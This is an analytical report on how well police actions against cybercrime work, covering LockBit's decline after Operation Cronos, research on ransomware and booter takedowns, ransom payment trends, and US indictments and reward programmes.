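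The drop from 194 affiliates to 69 probably overstates the loss of capable attackers. LockBitSupp had removed affiliates who had brought in no ransom payments, and by the NCA's count up to 114 of the 194 fit that description. Removing all 114 would leave 80, close to 69, so much of the drop could be people who had never earned the group anything. But the NCA also found that the remaining attackers were less skilled, which suggests that some productive affiliates had left too. The operation played a part even in the removals, since LockBitSupp made them while looking for police infiltrators.

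### Arrests outside Russia

In October 2024 police announced four more arrests in the third phase of Operation Cronos. Governments also sanctioned an affiliate with strong links to Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime group, according to the Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut*. LockBit had denied working with Evil Corp, so the announcement again contradicted the group's word. In February, police had found that LockBit still held data that victims had paid it to delete.

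The most important arrest had already happened in August, when Israeli police detained Rostislav Panev at the United States' request. Panev, a 51-year-old with Russian and Israeli citizenship, is accused of developing software for LockBit since it began. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Dual Russian And Israeli National As Developer Of Lockbit*, his computer held administrator passwords for a hidden store containing the source code for StealBit and for several versions of the program that affiliates used to build their attacks. He also had login details for the control panel.

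Panev told the Israeli authorities that he had worked for the group and received regular payments in cryptocurrency. He admitted writing code to switch off antivirus software, spread malicious programs across a victim's network, and print the ransom note on every printer connected to it. Investigators traced payments of about $10,000 a month from LockBit's administrator to Panev, totaling over $230,000 between June 2022 and February 2024. Khoroshev allegedly received far more, $100 million.

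Prosecutors did not explain how they had identified Panev, but those payments cover the same months as the attack records that police had seized, so the seizure may have helped investigators find him or build the case against him. If so, his arrest was partly a delayed result of the takedown. It also depended on his being in Israel, which was willing to extradite one of its own citizens, whereas Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

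Israel extradited Panev on March 13, 2025, and a judge in New Jersey ordered him held until trial. By then, American prosecutors had charged seven LockBit members there, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Dual Russian And Israeli National Extradited To The United States*. Panev and two affiliates, Mikhail Vasiliev and Ruslan Astamirov, were in custody, and the other four, including Khoroshev, were still free. Vasiliev and Astamirov had pleaded guilty in July 2024, but prosecutors had charged them before the February 2024 operation, so their convictions are weak evidence of what it achieved.

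### An unknown intruder leaks the database

In May 2025 somebody broke into LockBit's systems again, defaced the affiliates' control panels and published a link to a copy of the database behind them. Akamai, an American internet company, attributes the breach to unknown actors. The intruder could have been a rival, a disgruntled affiliate or a police force that did not announce its operation.

The database contained nearly 60,000 Bitcoin addresses, which investigators can use to trace payments. It also listed 75 administrators and affiliates with access to the panel, according to Arete, a company that helps victims of cyber attacks. LockBit still stored their passwords, such as "Lockbitproud231", as readable text, although police had copied all its data fifteen months earlier. Even small websites normally scramble passwords so that a thief cannot read them.

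The 75 accounts are close in number to the 69 active affiliates that the NCA had counted a year earlier. Naming and sanctioning Khoroshev may still have driven others away, because the 2025 figure includes administrators and anyone who had an account, active or not, and new recruits could have replaced people who left.

Arete expected the leak to weaken the remaining affiliates' trust, an effect police had also sought by publishing their own screenshots. Akamai believed LockBit had already become less active after Operation Cronos but stayed influential until the leak. LockBit also listed no victims for months in 2025. The leak is one plausible reason, but the loss of a longtime developer, the sanctions on the group's leader and its preparation of a new version of its software could also have contributed. The lack of listings does not prove that attacks had stopped.

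### LockBit 5.0 and the listings of 2026

The group released a new version, LockBit 5.0, in September 2025. By then Panev had been in custody for 13 months, so the group could evidently produce software without him. The *Lockbit5* page on RansomLook, a site that tracks ransomware groups, links the new operation to LockBitSupp and Wazawaka. American prosecutors say these are aliases of, respectively, Khoroshev and Mikhail Matveev, whom they have also charged.

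RansomLook had counted 336 listings under the new name by August 22, 2026, or a little under 30 a month since September 2025. About 100 victims a month had negotiated with LockBit in the 20 months before the seizure. The comparison is rough, because leak sites mostly omit victims who pay, but it suggests that LockBit remained well below its old level.

LockBit posted 26 and then 33 victims on its leak site in two consecutive weeks in June 2026, according to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026). If those were all new attacks, the group briefly matched its pace from before the seizure. But from early August it posted only four to ten a week, and RansomLook recorded 18 in the 30 days to August 22. The June burst could have come from one successful method of breaking in or from a backlog of older victims. LockBit padded its site in 2024, so the June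 figures may be inflated too.

All these figures are based on the group's own claims. In August 2026 LockBit listed US Bank as a victim and gave it 14 days to pay. The bank said it was investigating but had no indication that anyone had entered its network, according to SC Media's *US Bank investigates LockBit ransomware claims of data breach* (2026). Between August 31 and September 4 the group listed nine victims worldwide. Four were Dutch, including a doctors' practice, and none of the four had publicly confirmed a break-in when IntelFusions reported the claims.

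Some accounts nevertheless treat LockBit as finished. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026), which summarizes the FBI's view, gives the group's years of operation as 2020 to 2024. It appeared in July 2026, the month after LockBit listed 59 victims in a fortnight. Its claim that the operation ended LockBit's dominance is better supported. LockBit once accounted for at least a quarter of the world's ransomware attacks, but in August 2026 it was listing about one victim every two days.

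## What takedowns have been measured to achieve

After police seized their servers, LockBit lost most of its business, BlackCat carried on, and Hive's members dropped the name. To learn what usually happens, researchers have to compare many operations or study one with better data than a leak site provides, and only a few have tried.

### Twenty-nine actions against ransomware groups

Meurs and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure the effects of interventions against ransomware groups. They used a list of 12,250 victims that 134 groups had named on leak sites between December 2019 and March 2024. They ran 670 Google searches for outside interventions against these groups, checked the results against sanctions lists and interviews with experts, and found 29. They then recorded what each targeted group did next. They counted a group as stopped if it named no more victims,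 unless it had rebranded, meaning its members had resumed work under a new name.

In 12 of the 29 cases, the group had stopped or rebranded before anyone acted. Sanctions tended to come latest. Babuk, for example, had named its last victim more than two years before the sanctions. The other 17 cases turned out as follows.

| Action | Group continued | Group stopped | Group rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|
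| Takedown alone | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown and arrests | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown and free decryption tool | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takedown, decryption tool and arrests | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arrests alone | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Decryption tool alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sanctions alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen cryptocurrency alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Eight of these cases included a takedown of the leak site, and the group stopped in five of them. In the nine cases without a takedown, only two groups stopped. Yet nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts whom Meurs and colleagues interviewed expected a leak-site takedown to have only symbolic effects.

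The numbers are very small, though. If takedowns made no difference, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 15% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples).

The paper's own list of dates also makes several of the seven stops look doubtful. Egregor appears twice, for arrests on February 10, 2021, and for a takedown six days later, although it named its last victim on the day of the arrests. DarkSide counts as stopped, but the paper elsewhere traces it through a successor called BlackMatter to BlackCat, and it is unclear whether police or the group itself took down DarkSide's site. All five sanctions on the list came after the sanctioned group had named its last victim, so it is hard to see how one of them could have stopped a group.

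That leaves four groups that stopped at about the time police acted: Egregor, NetWalker, Ragnar Locker and Hive. Meurs and colleagues record arrests in all four cases, although the FBI announced none when it shut Hive down. BlackCat and Trigona lost their leak sites without any arrests, Trigona to Ukrainian activists rather than police, and both groups continued. Arrests may therefore have contributed as much as server seizures to the four groups stopping. But LockBit kept going after both arrests and seizures, and with so few cases, one more exception would change the conclusion.

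### The missing comparison group

Meurs and colleagues report that the share of groups that stopped, seven out of 17, was statistically significant (p < 0.001). But they tested it against zero, so the result shows only that some groups stop after an intervention, which was not in doubt. A useful test would compare this share with the share of similar groups that stop when police leave them alone.

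Ransomware groups often shut down. Meurs and colleagues cite estimates by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that the average ransomware strain lasted 265 days in 2020, 153 in 2021 and 70 in 2022. Even large groups can disappear without a known takedown. RansomHub, the leading group after LockBit's decline, abruptly shut down in April 2025 for unclear reasons, according to *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025*, a report by the security company Check Point's research arm. If police had seized a RansomHub server that March, the takedown would have looked like a success.

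The short average lifespan probably exaggerates the problem. Meurs and colleagues confirmed that police prefer large targets, and a group with hundreds of victims is likely to last longer than one that names three companies and disappears. A fair test would match each targeted group with others of similar size and age, then count how many in each set closed within, say, three months.

Seventeen cases are also too few to support the conclusion by Meurs and colleagues that groups typically do not rebrand in response to an intervention. Two of the 17 groups rebranded afterwards, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.21). Rebranding was already common before police intervened, having happened in eight of the 29 cases.

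They also say that groups which continued typically had fewer victims afterwards. The number of victims fell in six of their nine before-and-after comparisons and rose in three. The average change was not statistically significant (p = 0.143), meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least as large about one time in seven.

The comparisons also cover unequal periods. LockBit 3.0, the version of the software then in use, had 1,574 victims before the February 2024 seizure and 19 after it, but the second figure covers only 13 days. It had 902 victims before the arrest of a LockBit affiliate in June 2023 and 691 after. If LockBit 3.0 began listing victims in mid-2022, the period before the arrest lasted about a year and the period after it less than nine months, so the monthly rate hardly changed.

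The data end on March 4, 2024, so they exclude some groups' later failures. BlackCat counts as continuing, but it closed that month in an exit scam, in which its leaders apparently pretended that police had shut them down and kept their affiliates' share of the money. The data also exclude LockBit's long decline.

*A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle* (Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues, 2025) covers much of that decline. The researchers' software visited LockBit's leak site every six hours for 532 days, until December 2024, and tracked 1,856 victims. New listings surged in May 2024, levelled off after an arrest in August and fell sharply after police announced four more arrests on October 1. The server that held the stolen files, which the seizure had missed, stayed online throughout.

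Pa Pa and colleagues also looked at victims whose listings were removed from the site before their deadline, often a sign that they had paid. Before the seizure, many listings were removed more than ten days early. Afterwards, nearly all early removals came in the last five days, perhaps because victims took the threats less seriously. Of 83 victims whose data LockBit had offered to sell or delete for a set price, 77 were never relisted. LockBit relisted the other six without a price, probably giving their data away. These observations are detailed but cover only one group, so they cannot show how much business LockBit would have lost to rivals anyway.

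A later study, *Examining Shocks to Ransomware Groups* (Meurs, 2025), does have a comparison group. Meurs, by then speaking for the Dutch police, presented it in a talk at Cambridge. It followed the leak sites of 176 groups up to March 2025 and used a survival model, which medical researchers use to compare patients. The model estimates how much a shock, such as a seizure or a quarrel among affiliates, raises a group's risk of closing compared with groups that have not had one. Because highly visible groups attract police sooner, a first stage estimates which groups were likely to suffer a shock.

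Police action and internal disputes both shortened the life of a leak site, and the effect was strongest when a group suffered both. This is better evidence that takedowns and arrests have an effect than the count of 17 cases. But the model can adjust only for measured differences, and a group that is already falling apart may be easier for police to infiltrate. Police action and internal disputes are also hard to separate, since police helped start the internal dispute about informers that followed the LockBit seizure.

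### Sites that sell denial-of-service attacks

Researchers have much better data on denial-of-service attacks, a pettier crime in which someone floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booters often use reflectors, badly configured servers that answer a small request with a much larger reply. The booter forges the victim's address on the request, so the reply goes to the victim.

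On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. A second wave in May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in the first. The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters to warn anyone who registered that the attacks were illegal.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. They had helped police identify the largest booters, and they ran the web page to which police redirected visitors from the seized domains, so they could count the people still trying to reach those sites.

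After the first wave of takedowns, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, typically within two days. But the replacement sites received 80 to 90% fewer visits than the originals, even though most had nearly the same name.

Vu and colleagues used four sources to measure the number of attacks. Two were networks of honeypots, decoy reflectors that record the requests they receive. Weekly attacks fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 in one network after the first wave, and from 80,000 to 40,000 in the other. The security company Netscout recorded a smaller fall in attacks of the type booters favour, from roughly 100,000 to 70,000. The fourth source was the running totals that booters publish to impress customers, which showed attacks falling from 55 million a week to 45 million.

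Vu and colleagues put the overall fall at 20 to 40%. To check that it was more than ordinary variation, they compared the counts with those predicted from the season and the earlier trend. On that basis, the estimated fall ranges from 13% to 43% depending on the source. The individual estimates are imprecise, and the one for the first honeypot network could be anything from 3% to 62%. Two of the four sources had also shown a significant drop around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable seizure, so the holidays may explain part of the fall in 2022.

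Attacks returned to their earlier level within about six weeks, and the second wave had no measurable effect on them. The two largest booters, which together claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both waves, and new small services accounted for most of the recovery. Six weeks of fewer attacks is still worth having when there are tens of thousands a week, but a six-week pause might only postpone a single AI training run.

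The seizures did seem to change attitudes. Forum users wrote more about the risk of arrest and less often claimed that booters were legal. One operator put his source code up for sale, and another advertised for freelance programming work.

Booters were also easier targets than a ransomware group in Russia. American companies had registered 43 of the 49 domains in the first wave, and police arrested suspects in the United States and Britain. The American share fell from 88% to 69% in the second wave, which suggests that some operators were already moving their domains out of reach.

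*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of the FBI's seizure of 15 booter domains in December 2018, is less encouraging. The researchers bought attacks on their own equipment from four booters to learn what the traffic looked like. They then searched for the same patterns in records from two internet providers and a major exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another.

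Requests to reflectors fell steeply after the seizure. For one type of reflector, traffic at the exchange dropped to less than a quarter of its earlier level. Yet Kopp and colleagues found no significant fall in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems under attack. The FBI had seized the websites where booters sold attacks, but the reflectors stayed online for anyone to use. One booter switched to a domain it had registered six months before, where customers' old passwords still worked, and within three days the new site was among the million most popular on the internet.

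These results raise a doubt about the honeypot figures for 2022, because honeypots also count requests to reflectors rather than damage to the targets. Netscout's figures come from networks under attack, and they fell too, but by less. Kopp and colleagues counted a system as under attack only if it received more than a gigabit per second from more than ten reflectors, so they may have missed a decline in smaller attacks.

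Botnet takedowns appear to have similarly short-lived effects. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work on spam by Edwards and colleagues, which found that most botnet takedowns had minimal effect after six weeks. Takedowns in which police seized equipment had the most lasting effects. Ife and colleagues followed three malware operations after takedown attempts in 2015 and found that they moved their activity elsewhere or carried on despite the attempts.

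Warning adverts are the cheapest police measure in this field and one of the best tested. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling British users who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, which gave researchers a comparison group that most studies of takedowns lack. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped, and later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

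### Where the offenders go

A group can shut down permanently while its members keep committing the same crime. Criminologists call this displacement, meaning that the crime moves to another group, name, place or method. Leak sites are a poor way to detect it because they show which group was behind an attack but not which affiliate carried it out, and that affiliate may have worked for three groups in a year.

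RansomHub's closure gives a rough idea of how much activity moves to other groups when one shuts down. Its affiliates had listed about 75 victims a month. In the following quarter, listings by Qilin, an established rival, rose from 35 a month to almost 70, and Check Point Research thinks many RansomHub affiliates had moved there. If they accounted for all of Qilin's growth, it would equal a little under half of RansomHub's former output. The other affiliates may have joined different groups or given up.

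A takedown can set back even the criminals who move elsewhere. Meurs and colleagues describe a study of drug dealers who moved to a new online market after police closed their old one. Most started under new identities and so lost the reputations they had built with customers. A ransomware affiliate who changes groups may also have to pay a deposit, learn new software and trust strangers with his share of the money. SC Media reported that after the 2024 takedowns some affiliates appeared to have gone independent, and that the number of groups had grown while the total number of victims they listed stayed about the same.

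Smaller groups can be worse for their victims. A big group wants a reputation for supplying decryption keys that work, but a group that expects to last only two months has little reason to care about its reputation. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) gives the example of Obscura, whose faulty software permanently destroys any file larger than a gigabyte, whether or not the victim pays.

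Crime can also move to other countries. The United States once accounted for more than half of LockBit's listed victims. In the first quarter of 2026 it accounted for 21%, followed by Italy and Brazil at just under 9% each. Check Point Research suspects that LockBit is avoiding countries that pursue it, but acknowledges that the group may instead have recruited affiliates who work elsewhere. If LockBit is avoiding those countries, American police have protected American companies partly by shifting attacks to companies in countries such as Brazil, and a study that counted only American victims would overstate the benefit.

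### Ransomware totals and payments

The number of victims listed on leak sites each quarter has more than doubled since the LockBit seizure. Check Point Research counted 977 in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,285 in the first quarter of 2025. The quarterly total reached a record 2,416 at the end of 2025, then fell to 2,122 in early 2026. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* reports 2,139 victims for the second quarter of 2026, a third more than a year before, and a record 93 active groups.

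Other trackers get different results. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that the security company Black Kite counted 146 active groups in June 2026. TechNadu's *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats* says that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, has reported a decline in attacks.

Even if the leak-site totals are right, they don't show that takedowns failed, because ransomware might have grown faster without them. The totals also depend on many things that police action against one group cannot affect. In early 2025 a group called Cl0p exploited a flaw in a single company's file-transfer software and added about 390 victims in one burst. Excluding Cl0p, the 7% fall between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 becomes a 5% rise.

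Listings can even increase because fewer victims pay. Suppose ransomware groups attack 1,000 companies and name only those that refuse to pay. If 700 pay one year and only 300 pay the next, the number of companies named rises from 300 to 700, although the number of attacks is the same and the criminals may be earning less.

Something like this may be happening. Chainalysis estimates that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. But the median payment rose by 368% in 2025 to nearly $60,000, so the criminals' total income changed little.

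Chainalysis's first estimates of that income were almost the same for 2024 and 2025, at $813 million and about $820 million, while the number of claimed victims grew by half. The $813 million estimate is reported by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. Chainalysis now puts 2024 at $892 million, which makes the 2025 figure 8% lower. That decline could disappear, because investigators keep identifying more of the criminals' accounts and Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to approach or pass $900 million.

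Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* quotes Chainalysis calling the trend "a major win against the ransomware ecosystem". It is unclear how much the police contributed. The share of victims who pay was falling before the LockBit seizure, and better backups would also reduce it. So would false claims of attacks by ransomware groups, if Chainalysis counts the supposed victims as companies that refused to pay. But the steepest fall came in the year after police revealed that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete, and that disclosure may have persuaded some victims that paying was pointless.

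## Public indictments and reward offers

Police can seize a server without knowing who runs it, but prosecutors need evidence against a particular person to bring charges. In American federal cases, they usually present that evidence to a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear only the prosecution's side. The grand jury can indict a suspect who is in Russia if enough jurors find probable cause to believe that the suspect committed a crime, and the court can then issue an arrest warrant.

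A federal trial cannot begin without the defendant, so charges against someone in a haven may go untested for years. They can stay open that long if prosecutors filed them within the time limit, which is five years for most federal crimes. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a cybercrime news site, describes a 2012 indictment of the Jabber Zeus group, which stole tens of millions of dollars from American businesses. The indictment listed one member, known online as MrICQ, only as "John Doe #3". Yuriy Rybtsov, a Ukrainian, lost his last appeal against extradition from Italy and arrived in Nebraska in custody in October 2025 to face that charge.

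Even if a trial is unlikely, prosecutors must be ready to prove the case in public. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, point out that this keeps prosecutors from using much of what governments know about hackers. A court might not admit information from spies and intercepted messages, and using it could expose the source. Building a case is also slow. An indictment that prosecutors unsealed in 2018 concerned hacking that ended in 2015.

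### Keeping charges secret or publishing them

A judge can seal an indictment, which keeps it secret until an arrest or until prosecutors choose to publish it. A suspect who does not know about the charges is more likely to travel. American prosecutors charged Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian hacker, in 2013. Police in Turkey arrested him, and the charges became public only in December 2015, when he faced them in the United States.

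Sealed charges help only if prosecutors have already filed them when a suspect can be arrested abroad. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers who had come to the Netherlands to hack the international chemical weapons watchdog, and the Dutch expelled them. Hinck and Maurer think the officers escaped extradition to the United States probably because American prosecutors had no sealed charges ready. But the four carried diplomatic passports, and the Dutch government described the operation as military, so an indictment might not have been enough. That October the United States publicly charged seven Russian officers over the wider hacking campaign, but by then the four were out of reach.

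While an indictment is sealed, the suspect's partners, banks and victims do not learn of the charges. If he never leaves Russia, prosecutors lose the benefits of informing them and still do not get an arrest.

They tried both approaches with Media Land, an alleged bulletproof host in St Petersburg. The Record's *US unseals indictment against alleged operators of Russian bulletproof hosting service* reports that LockBit was a customer. In December 2024, a grand jury in Ohio secretly indicted Media Land, its sister company ML.Cloud and three Russians, Alexander Volosovik, Kirill Zatolokin and Yulia Pankova. The indictment became public on July 14, 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*.

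The charges were therefore secret for 19 months, but police had only about eleven months to surprise the suspects. In November 2025 the United States, joined by Britain and Australia, sanctioned all three, and from then on any of them could have guessed that a trip abroad was dangerous. No government has announced an arrest.

### What a public name does

Once a charge is public, people who work with the suspect have to consider whether the connection could harm them. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with stealing trade secrets from Siemens and two other firms. The company disbanded within about a month. It is unclear how much the charges achieved, because security researchers had already publicly linked Boyusec to China's Ministry of State Security, and its staff could have carried on elsewhere.

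Publicly naming suspects can also help others identify their colleagues. After the American, British and Dutch governments identified the Russian officers in 2018, the investigative group Bellingcat searched a vehicle registration list and found 305 people who appeared to work for the same intelligence service. An officer on such a list is less useful for secret work abroad, even if he is never charged.

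Public charges often come with sanctions, but the Treasury can also impose sanctions without an indictment or a trial, and they take effect at once. Foreign banks that need access to dollars often refuse customers under American sanctions, so the effects can reach well beyond America.

For ransomware, the main effect is on payments. In November 2018 prosecutors charged two Iranians with attacks on victims including the city governments of Atlanta and Newark. The Treasury sanctioned two more Iranians connected with the scheme and, for the first time, published sanctioned people's Bitcoin addresses. Exchanges could then recognise and refuse money from those addresses. The men could still create new addresses in seconds, but they would have to hide their link to the old ones.

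Sanctions on a person legally apply whatever name his group uses. If Dmitry Khoroshev, the alleged leader of LockBit, started a group under another name, Americans still could not legally pay him. But a victim may have no way of knowing who runs the new group, so rebranding can restore some of the lost income.

A named suspect also risks arrest if he visits the United States or a country that cooperates with it. This matters a lot to a young hacker who hoped for a career abroad, but little to an army officer who had no plans to leave China.

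Publishing an indictment can backfire. When prosecutors charged the North Korean programmer Park Jin Hyok in 2018 over the hacking of Sony, his government denied that he existed, and some commentators feared that it would punish or kill him to make the denial true. Companies present a different problem, because they can send lawyers to fight the charges without risking anyone's freedom. Concord Management, a Russian company accused of paying for online interference in the 2016 American election, did this, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges against it and a related company. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S. to Prosecute Them*, saw this as a new challenge to the whole approach of public indictments. A defendant who contests a case is entitled to see much of the evidence, so a foreign company with little to lose can use the trial to learn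 what investigators know.

### Do charges deter foreign hackers?

The best-known criticism, *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams 2018), calls the indictment policy "a magnificent failure" on the public evidence. An indictment may embarrass a few Chinese officers and stop them travelling, but the stolen secrets are worth billions of dollars to China. Goldsmith and Williams, both American legal scholars, see no reason why such minor penalties for individuals would change China's policy when the state benefits so much from it.

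The best evidence that indicting state hackers can work comes from the first such case. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing from American companies. In September 2015, President Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that neither country would support hacking to steal commercial secrets for its own firms. Security companies then reported a marked fall in thefts by Chinese hackers.

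Goldsmith and Williams think the fall had other causes. Chinese hackers had become better at hiding, and Xi was cracking down on officials who hacked for private profit. The thefts never stopped, and several described in the 2017 and 2018 indictments happened after Xi's promise.

It is also unclear whether the indictment led to the promise. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, China arrested several hackers from a list the American government had supplied. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Indictments* attributes the arrests to the threat of sanctions, which could have hurt Chinese companies directly. In June 2014, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who helped military hackers steal designs for American aircraft. Hinck and Maurer cite later reporting that Chinese officials took his arrest even more seriously than the indictment of the five officers.

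Hinck and Maurer, who are often cited as defenders of the policy, largely agree with its critics about deterrence. They examined 24 cases, most of them unsealed between 2014 and 2019, in which American prosecutors charged 93 foreigners with hacking or online influence campaigns that had known or suspected state backing. Police had arrested only 6% of those charged. They write that, on this record, charges do not seem to hurt foreign governments enough to make them stop.

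Hinck and Maurer defend the policy on other grounds. A detailed indictment helps companies recognise the hackers' methods and gives allied governments something concrete to support. When prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers in December 2018, twelve allies issued statements criticising China. The charges also make arrests possible, and freelance hackers may be less willing to work for a government if they could lose their freedom to travel. Hinck and Maurer compare the use of indictments to the fight against organised crime, in which police expect to reduce the harm rather than end it.

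The two pairs disagree more sharply about what charges signal. Goldsmith and Williams argue that a government that publicises thefts without punishing anyone shows every other adversary that it is weak. Hinck and Maurer report the opposite worry, that a government that charges only some hackers will seem to tolerate the rest. Neither pair has direct evidence of how foreign governments read these signals.

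Later Chinese cases support those who doubt that indictments deter hacking. In February 2020 prosecutors charged Chinese hackers with stealing personal records from Equifax, an American credit agency, in 2017, three years after the first indictment of Chinese officers. Williams wrote in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* that Chinese state hacking had not meaningfully diminished and that the accused would almost certainly never stand trial. The theft is stronger evidence that indictments had failed to deter than that Xi broke his promise, because the promise mainly concerned commercial secrets.

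The Russian record is more mixed. Evgeniy Bogachev, whom prosecutors charged in 2014 with running a botnet, remains on the FBI's wanted list. Khoroshev's alias is linked to the version of LockBit that appeared more than a year after governments named him. But in 2017 Canadian police arrested Karim Baratov, a hacker for hire who had helped Russian intelligence officers break into Yahoo accounts. He went to prison in the United States, though the officers he worked for did not. That fits Hinck and Maurer's view that the policy works better against freelancers than against the governments that hire them.

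The Goldsmith and Williams argument also applies less directly to ransomware. With state hacking, the government benefits while individuals face the penalties. A ransomware leader gets the benefits and faces the penalties himself, so a personal penalty could in principle change his mind. But if he has made $100 million, he may be willing to give up foreign holidays for it.

A better test would compare hackers whom prosecutors named publicly with similar hackers whom they charged in secret at about the same time. If publicity changes behaviour, the named hackers should commit fewer attacks or lose more partners. The Justice Department has the list of sealed cases, but nobody outside it can make the comparison until the cases are unsealed.

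### How the reward programmes work

The US State Department runs several reward programmes. The oldest, Rewards for Justice, began in 1984 to help catch terrorists and now also covers hackers who work for foreign governments. The narcotics programme dates from 1986. A third, authorised in 2013, covers transnational organised crime, including cybercrime, arms trafficking and the illegal transfer of American technology, according to the department's *Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program (TOCRP) Program Overview* (2023).

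One statute, the U.S. Code's *Department of State rewards program*, authorizes all of these reward offers. It allows payment to "any individual" whose information leads to an arrest or conviction in any country. American and foreign officials cannot collect rewards for information they supply as part of their duties. The statute does not exclude criminals, so a ransomware developer could in principle be paid for informing on his boss.

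The State Department can pay some rewards without an arrest. It can pay for information that identifies or locates a leader of an organised crime group, disrupts the group's finances or helps to dismantle it. It can also pay for the identity or location of someone who helps hack computers on a foreign government's orders. These provisions matter in a haven, where a suspect may not be arrested even if an informant gives their exact address.

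The usual maximum reward is $25 million, though the Secretary of State can approve more in terrorism cases. Most narcotics offers go no higher than $5 million. For an organised crime reward, an interagency committee must agree on the target and the amount before the Secretary gives final approval. After a tip produces results, a US agency or embassy asks the State Department to pay the informant. The Secretary must personally approve any payment above $100,000, and needs the Attorney General's agreement if the case falls under federal criminal law.

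An informant who is refused payment has little recourse. Offers are for "up to" a certain sum, the Secretary of State has discretion over the payment, and the statute rules out any appeal to a court. The State Department must report each payment to Congress, but it can classify the report, which protects informants and also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the programmes pay as promised.

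### The informant's choice

Suppose a programmer in Moscow knows where a ransomware leader lives. Let *R* be the sum he expects if the government pays, and *p* the probability that it will. Let *q* be the probability that his colleagues or the Russian authorities find out, and *L* the harm they would then do to him or his family. Finally, let *C* be the cost of leaving the country, including his lost income. If he cares only about these things, he should talk when

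*p × R > q × L + C.*

Rostislav Panev, the accused LockBit developer, allegedly earned about $10,000 a month. A programmer with the same pay might see an offer of "up to $10 million" for information on his group's leader, payable only on arrest. If he expects to receive $2 million and sees a 5% chance that the leader will ever be caught, the offer is worth $100,000 to him, less than a year's pay. Doubling the reward would raise its value to $200,000, which is still unlikely to make him leave home.

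Now suppose the government will pay for the leader's location whether or not an arrest follows, and the programmer thinks he has a 50% chance of being paid. The same $2 million offer then has an expected value of $1 million to him, or more than eight years' pay. These numbers are invented, but they show why the condition for payment can matter more than the size of the offer.

The risk of reprisal is harder to price. If only three people know the leader's address, his friends can work out who gave it to the police, so the most valuable information is often the most dangerous to sell. A government can reduce *L* by protecting the informant's identity and *C* by helping him settle abroad. The American statute allows the Secretary to protect informants and their immediate families, but American officials cannot guard a brother or grandmother who stays in Moscow.

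A reward offer might help even if nobody accepts it. A leader who knows that any of his colleagues could earn millions by betraying him may tell them less, trust fewer recruits and spend time looking for traitors. The suspicion that followed the LockBit seizure makes this plausible, but police had already entered that group's systems, so the case does not show what a reward would do on its own.

### Three offers for hackers

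In 2019 the United States offered up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest of Maksim Yakubets, a Ukrainian-born Russian citizen. American authorities accuse him of leading Evil Corp, which stole more than $100 million from companies in the United States and Europe. Seven years later he still appears to be free. Police have arrested two of his alleged associates from the Jabber Zeus group, Vyacheslav Penchukov in 2022 as he travelled to meet his wife in Switzerland, and Rybtsov in Italy. KrebsOnSecurity does not connect either arrest with a reward, but it says the circumstances of Rybtsov's arrest are unclear, so a paid tip is possible.

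The Media Land offer of July 2026 has a different purpose. The US government already knew who the three suspects were and that they lived in St Petersburg. It offered up to $10 million, with possible relocation, for information about their associates with links to a foreign government, their hacking activities and any government-linked use of their servers. It published posters in English and Russian with a Tor address for tips. An informant could earn the reward without anyone going to prison, and the United States could learn how closely a criminal business worked with the Russian state.

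The announcement came a day after the European Union added to the pressure on the company with its own sanctions, according to *Three Russian Nationals Indicted for International Cybercrimes* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio). The investigation lasted seven years, according to the same source, and prosecutors attribute $62 million in losses to criminals who used the two hosting companies. If the company loses customers, it will be hard to tell whether the charges, the sanctions or the reward drove them away.

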